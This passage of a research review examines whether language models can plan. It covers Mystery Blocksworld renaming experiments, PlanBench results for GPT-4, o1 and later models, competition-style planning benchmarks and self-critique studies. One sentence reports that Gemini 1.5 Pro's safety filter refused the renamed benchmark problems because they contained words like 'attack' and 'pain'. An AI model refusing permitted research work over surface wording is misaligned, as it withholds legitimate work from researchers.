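Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that names from a coherent alternative setting, such as gardening or a court case, make it harder for the model to set aside their usual meaning. Some results fit this well. QwQ solved only 7% of the problems that used "release" for picking up and "grasp" for putting down, which is nearly the reverse of what those words usually mean. But the cooking names are just as coherent as the gardening ones and led to a score five times as high. "Connect" and "disconnect" are quite good names for stacking and unstacking, yet the score for that set was among the lowest. Word meanings probably do interfere, but coherence alone doesn't predict how strongly.

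QwQ did about as well with the invented words, which are short, pronounceable and meaningless, as with the original deceptive names. So for this model, the familiar meanings of "attack" and "feast" seem to have had little extra effect on its score. Most of the fall from 96% came from losing the Blocksworld vocabulary or from the awkward sentence pattern, which all the renamed prompts shared.

QwQ scored high on random strings because it identified the disguised problem as Blocksworld in its chain of thought and translated the strings back into the usual actions. These answers took only about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in QwQ's training data. They didn't see QwQ recognise the problem under the other sets of names. Random strings are therefore a poor way to test whether models trained after the benchmark became well known can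 plan without familiar cues. The awkward sentence pattern didn't stop QwQ from solving most of the problems once it had identified them as Blocksworld.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Kharlapenko and colleagues then collected QwQ's vectors for each action every 200 tokens and subtracted the average over all the actions in the same set of names. If the vectors came to reflect what the actions do, those for "attack", "plant" and "whisper" should become more alike, because each means "pick up" in its own set of names. They did become more alike, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, and the vectors for different actions became less alike.

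To test whether this change helped QwQ solve problems, the researchers took vectors from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the early part of new attempts. At the chosen layer, they replaced the vector h for an action or fact with

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

rescaled to the length of h, where v was the late vector for the same item. With the original deceptive names, accuracy rose by up to 11 percentage points. That figure comes from the best of four layers, however, and the statistically significant gains averaged over the sets of names were only 1.4 to 1.8 points. The evidence that QwQ forms a description of the actions that doesn't depend on their names is fairly good. The evidence that this description is what makes it succeed is much weaker.

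QwQ's results are hard to classify as either reasoning or pattern matching. Its score depends heavily on names, as GPT-4's did, but it also seems to work out what unfamiliar names stand for when it can use thousands of tokens to do so. GPT-4 usually had to write its plan straight away. The two models had different training, so we can't infer from QwQ that GPT-4 would have succeeded with more tokens. But a low score under new names doesn't by itself show that a model can't learn what the names mean.

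### Replacing names gradually

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separate two reasons why a model might fail. A problem can be structurally complex, which they measure by the length of its shortest plan, or its symbols can be hard for the model to interpret. Renaming affects only how hard the symbols are to interpret. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, another Alibaba model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems in versions with different shares of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless tokens. They wrote all the prompts in PDDL, included no solved example, and told the model to reason through the states before giving its plan.

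| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| 100% | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |

The model always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from malformed or impossible actions. With only 40 problems, the margins of error are wide, at roughly 52% to 80% with the original names and 26% to 55% with all the names replaced. The overall decline is fairly convincing because every condition used the same problems, but the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance.

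Qwen kept more than half of its successes when every name was meaningless. In the closest comparable test, with zero-shot PDDL prompts, GPT-4 had kept three of its 106 successes. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 faced misleading words and a different set of problems. Some of the 40 problems in the 2026 study may also have been trivial, since they came from a pool of 126 that included 15 whose goal was already met at the start.

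Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to the model's difficulty interpreting the symbols. Their design rules out a change in the underlying problem as the cause, but it doesn't show where the difficulty arises. A model that chose the right move but miscopied its meaningless name would fail in the same way as one that chose the wrong move. Counting malformed actions separately from impossible ones at each level of renaming would help tell these errors apart.

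## What the results were said to show, and how later models tested it

People who cited the tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4 often treated three claims as one. The narrowest is that the two models failed most of the problems. A stronger claim is that they failed because they were retrieving familiar patterns instead of planning. The broadest is that no language model can plan, including models that nobody had built yet. The scores establish only the narrowest claim, and only for the prompts the group used.

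### From GPT-3 to language models in general

The title of the June 2022 preprint, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, reads like its broadest claim, but the only model tested was GPT-3, which wrote three valid plans in 500 attempts. Valmeekam and colleagues were more careful in the text, where they described the tasks as far beyond the current abilities of language models. They said in their conclusion that they were not claiming that language models could never reason well about actions and change.

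By February 2023, the group had tested three models and a sample of people, and its wording had become stronger. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that the comparison confirmed "that LLMs can't plan in autonomous mode". The claim covers only models working without outside help, but it isn't limited to the models of the time. In slides for a tutorial at ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, the group shortened the message to the slogan that language models can't plan but can help with planning. The presenters warned that their perspective was opinionated.

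OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On 5 April, Kambhampati (2023) opened a Twitter thread by joking that anyone afraid of GPT-4 going rogue could stop it with a simple planning problem. He reported that GPT-4 scored about 30% on Blocksworld, up from about 5% for earlier models, but only about 3% when the names in the problems were changed. The rest of the thread was more cautious. Kambhampati wrote that the successes "may be" due to pattern matching, said the limitation applied only in autonomous mode, and noted that publishing the renamed problems would make them available for training future models.

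### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati gave the full explanation in a September 2023 essay for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He said the remark about a rogue GPT-4 was tongue-in-cheek, and argued that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". The 2024 revision, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, defines the term more fully. A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model builds a likely continuation of its prompt word by word, combining pieces of its training text. It can therefore produce new text, but isn't guaranteed to reproduce existing text accurately.

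He compares the problem of distinguishing retrieval from reasoning to a job interview. The first interviewer to ask "Why are manhole covers round?" may have learned something about the candidate, but interviewers who ask it now mostly learn whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A model trained on much of the web has been trained on many such lists.

The retrieval explanation would be impossible to refute if every higher score could count as better retrieval. But it also predicts that scores should fall when the terms in a problem are renamed, and GPT-4's low scores on Mystery Blocksworld were consistent with that. Kambhampati's conclusion was broader. He wrote that he had found no compelling reason to believe that language models in general reason or plan in the normal sense, which is a weaker claim than saying that they can't.

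The 2023 essay also used "chain-of-thought prompting" to mean a person repeatedly correcting a model, which isn't its usual meaning. The revision drops the term. The mix-up matters because the models that later did well on these problems were trained to write long chains of thought.

Kambhampati's students also tested a new version of GPT-3.5 that had attracted attention for its chess playing. The blog post *Better at chess still sucks at planning* (2023) quotes his report that it was no better at planning. He took this as evidence that training on human feedback had not destroyed an ability GPT-3.5 once had.

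### The New Yorker and LessWrong

Cal Newport's *Can an A.I. Make Plans?* (2024) brought the subject to readers of the New Yorker. Its subheading limits the claim to today's systems, which it says struggle to imagine the future, "but that may soon change". One of the article's examples comes from Microsoft researchers, who asked GPT-4 for a poem whose last line reversed the words of its first. A news item from Arizona State's Fulton Schools of Engineering, also titled *Can An A.I. Make Plans?*, describes the article as focused on Kambhampati's work. Newport's own summary, *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, gives that work a smaller part and mentions block stacking as one of several difficulties that other researchers found after Microsoft's tests.

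Newport also differs from Kambhampati in arguing that GPT-4 failed because the tasks require simulating the future. PlanBench offers some support for this, since GPT-4 correctly predicted the state at the end of a plan less than a third of the time. A model could be poor at simulation whether or not it was also retrieving patterns.

On LessWrong, *LLM generality is a timeline crux* used the results in an argument about how soon AI might match human researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that making models larger could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. The post argued that this is less plausible if language models can't reason carefully in new situations, and that dangerous general AI would need at least one more breakthrough if neither scale nor added tools fixed that weakness.

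The author considered the weakness possible and gave a 65% chance that the existing architecture, with tools, would become capable of original AI research. The post also reported a rival explanation from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who thought the problem might be reliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 15 steps without an error only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Larger models make fewer errors, so on this view further scaling would solve the problem.

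### The September 2024 retest

The group kept running new models on its original 600 Blocksworld problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives results for ten conventional models and two from OpenAI's new o1 series, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The table shows how many of the 600 plans were valid for some of these models. A dash means the group published no result.

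| Model | Blocksworld, one-shot | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |
| o1-mini | – | 340 | – | 115 |
| o1-preview | – | 587 | 247 | 317 |

Among the conventional models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B had the best Blocksworld score, just under 63%. None reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 still had the highest score, with 26 problems solved. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems. Its safety filter flagged the prompt as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

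Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a key to the renamed problems. The prompt explained that "attack" meant picking up a block, that "harmony" meant an empty hand, and so on, and suggested planning in ordinary terms and then translating the plan back. GPT-4 still solved only 10%, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't be the whole reason for its low score. It seems to have been unable to combine translating with planning, though it could do some of each separately.

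o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It did better on the renamed problems without a solved example than with one, the opposite of GPT-4, so o1-preview was probably not copying the example's pattern. The group also made a version with new random strings, in case the old names had entered the training data, and o1-preview solved 224 of those 600 problems. The model may still have recognised the structure as Blocksworld, as QwQ-32B later did, but the group couldn't check because OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning.

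The ordinary test set was now nearly solved, so the group made harder problems. o1-preview solved 26 of 110 problems that had six to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. A constant rate of error per step doesn't explain so steep a fall. At that rate, if the original problems took about eight steps each, a model that solved 97.8% of them would solve about 89% of 40-step problems. The group noticed that o1-preview seemed to have a limit on how long it could reason, which may explain part of the fall.

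The group also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, such as having block c on block d and d on c. The model correctly called 27 of them impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full but useless plan for the other 54. In one answer it counted block a as being on c because a was on b and b was on c, although the prompt's formal definitions ruled that reading out.

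### Cost and guarantees

Running 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The o1 experiments cost the group $1,897.55 in total. The planner Fast Downward solved every problem on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on the ordinary problems and longer on the renamed ones.

Valmeekam and colleagues want evaluations to count cost, speed and guarantees as well as accuracy. PlanBench had not measured efficiency because a conventional model's running time depends only on the length of its answer, whereas o1 uses more time and money on some problems than on others. They also argue that a system that confidently writes wrong plans should not be used where safety is critical.

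These are good reasons to choose a planner for Blocksworld, but they aren't evidence that o1-preview can't plan. People are also slow and offer no guarantees, and 11 of the group's 50 human participants failed. One of the missing guarantees is easy to add, since VAL can reject any invalid plan.

The group's terminology is harder to defend. Valmeekam and colleagues classed o1 as a "large reasoning model" and continued to state that language models can't plan. They suspected that o1 worked in a fundamentally different way, but their best guess was that it was a modified GPT-4o with further training and a new way of producing answers. If o1 counts as a language model, its scores contradict the claim that language models can't plan in autonomous mode. Otherwise, the claim applies only to models without that kind of training.

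In a November 2024 follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, the LessWrong author complained of goalpost-moving. The result on renamed problems had weakened what the author considered the best evidence against general reasoning. The author raised the estimate for original AI research from 65% to 80% and now expected human-level AI sooner. A commenter objected that success on toy problems doesn't show that a model can cope with real-world complexity. The objection to the forecast is reasonable, but o1-preview's scores still removed much of the reason for the earlier doubt.

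### Competition-style problems

PlanBench's five-block problems were no longer hard enough to find the limits of the new models' abilities. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some problems needed more than 1,000 actions. The models received each problem in PDDL, with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, and had no access to tools. VAL checked the plans.

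For comparison, the researchers ran the widely used planner LAMA and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model released in 2026. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
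| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

These scores refute the broadest claim if it is taken to include reasoning models. A system that writes valid plans for more than 200 new competition-style problems can plan, by the standard of the group's own tests. Corrêa and colleagues conclude much the same, writing that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling".

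Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners is less secure because it depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, where a planner has to make and serve sandwiches, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. In Rovers, Gemini solved 16 problems while LAMA solved 34. The planners also ran on one processor core and often finished in seconds, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues agree with Kambhampati's group that language models use more computation than planners.

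The problems were new but came from existing domains, so the models could have seen similar ones in training. When names were replaced with random strings, Gemini's reasoning regularly identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, but never the other four. If Gemini depended on recalling familiar domains, renaming should have hurt it more in the ones it didn't recognise. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

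This is strong evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro does not rely on approximate retrieval, at least if retrieval means matching familiar names or domains. GPT-5 depended more on names and lost about a quarter of its successes. GPT-4.1, which lacks the newer models' reasoning training, lost all 20 of its successes, much as GPT-4 had lost nearly all of its successes on Mystery Blocksworld. So approximate retrieval may still explain GPT-4's results.

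Gemini's reasoning also shows that, on very large Blocksworld problems, it often used the simple method of moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks. This meant keeping track of the blocks through hundreds of moves.

### Can a model check its own plans?

Kambhampati had also argued that a model which retrieves its answers has no special ability to check them, and he wrote in his 2024 essay that self-checking made performance worse. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, using conventional models from October 2024. The model wrote a plan and checked it one action at a time. For each action, it listed the preconditions, decided whether they held and wrote out the next state. If it found a mistake, it tried again with the failed plan and the critique in its prompt, up to ten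 times.

On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it took a majority vote over five critiques of each plan. With a reliable outside checker, the score was 91.5%. On Mystery Blocksworld, the model's score rose from 22.3% to 37.8%. These scores aren't comparable with the group's zero-shot and one-shot results, because the planning prompt contained 16 solved examples.

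The wording of the critique prompt mattered a great deal. On a separate set with up to seven blocks, detailed instructions raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the domain rules and step-by-step instructions and asked only for a chain-of-thought evaluation, the score reached just 57.5%. Poor instructions may therefore explain some of the earlier failures at self-checking. The experiment undermines the argument that conventional models can't usefully check their own plans. It is weaker evidence on whether they retrieve the plans in the first place, since 16 examples also give a model more patterns to copy.

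### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, question whether planning is a single ability. They used ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions of eight types about planning problems. Some ask which actions are possible in a state or what an action changes. Others ask which facts could ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way.

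The researchers used a method from educational testing that estimates hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. In the version that best fitted their data, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Each θ is the model's level on one ability, and each b is how much of that ability the question demands. Because the two terms are multiplied, great strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Huang and colleagues interpret the two abilities as following the effects of individual actions and surveying everything that could happen. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but had little effect on the second.

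Another experiment supports the distinction. Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% with chain-of-thought reasoning on one type of question about which facts can become true. Its score rose to 70.0% when the researchers supplied a complete list of those facts, but fell to 35.4% when the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, mostly because its code described the problem incorrectly.

The study gives limited support to the view that some abilities used in planning don't improve just because a model is larger or reasons for longer, which is a narrower version of the broadest claim. It doesn't conflict with the competition-style results, since a model can write a valid plan without surveying every possibility, as Gemini did when it unstacked all the blocks. Huang and colleagues tested only openly released models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and acknowledge that larger proprietary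 models might behave differently.
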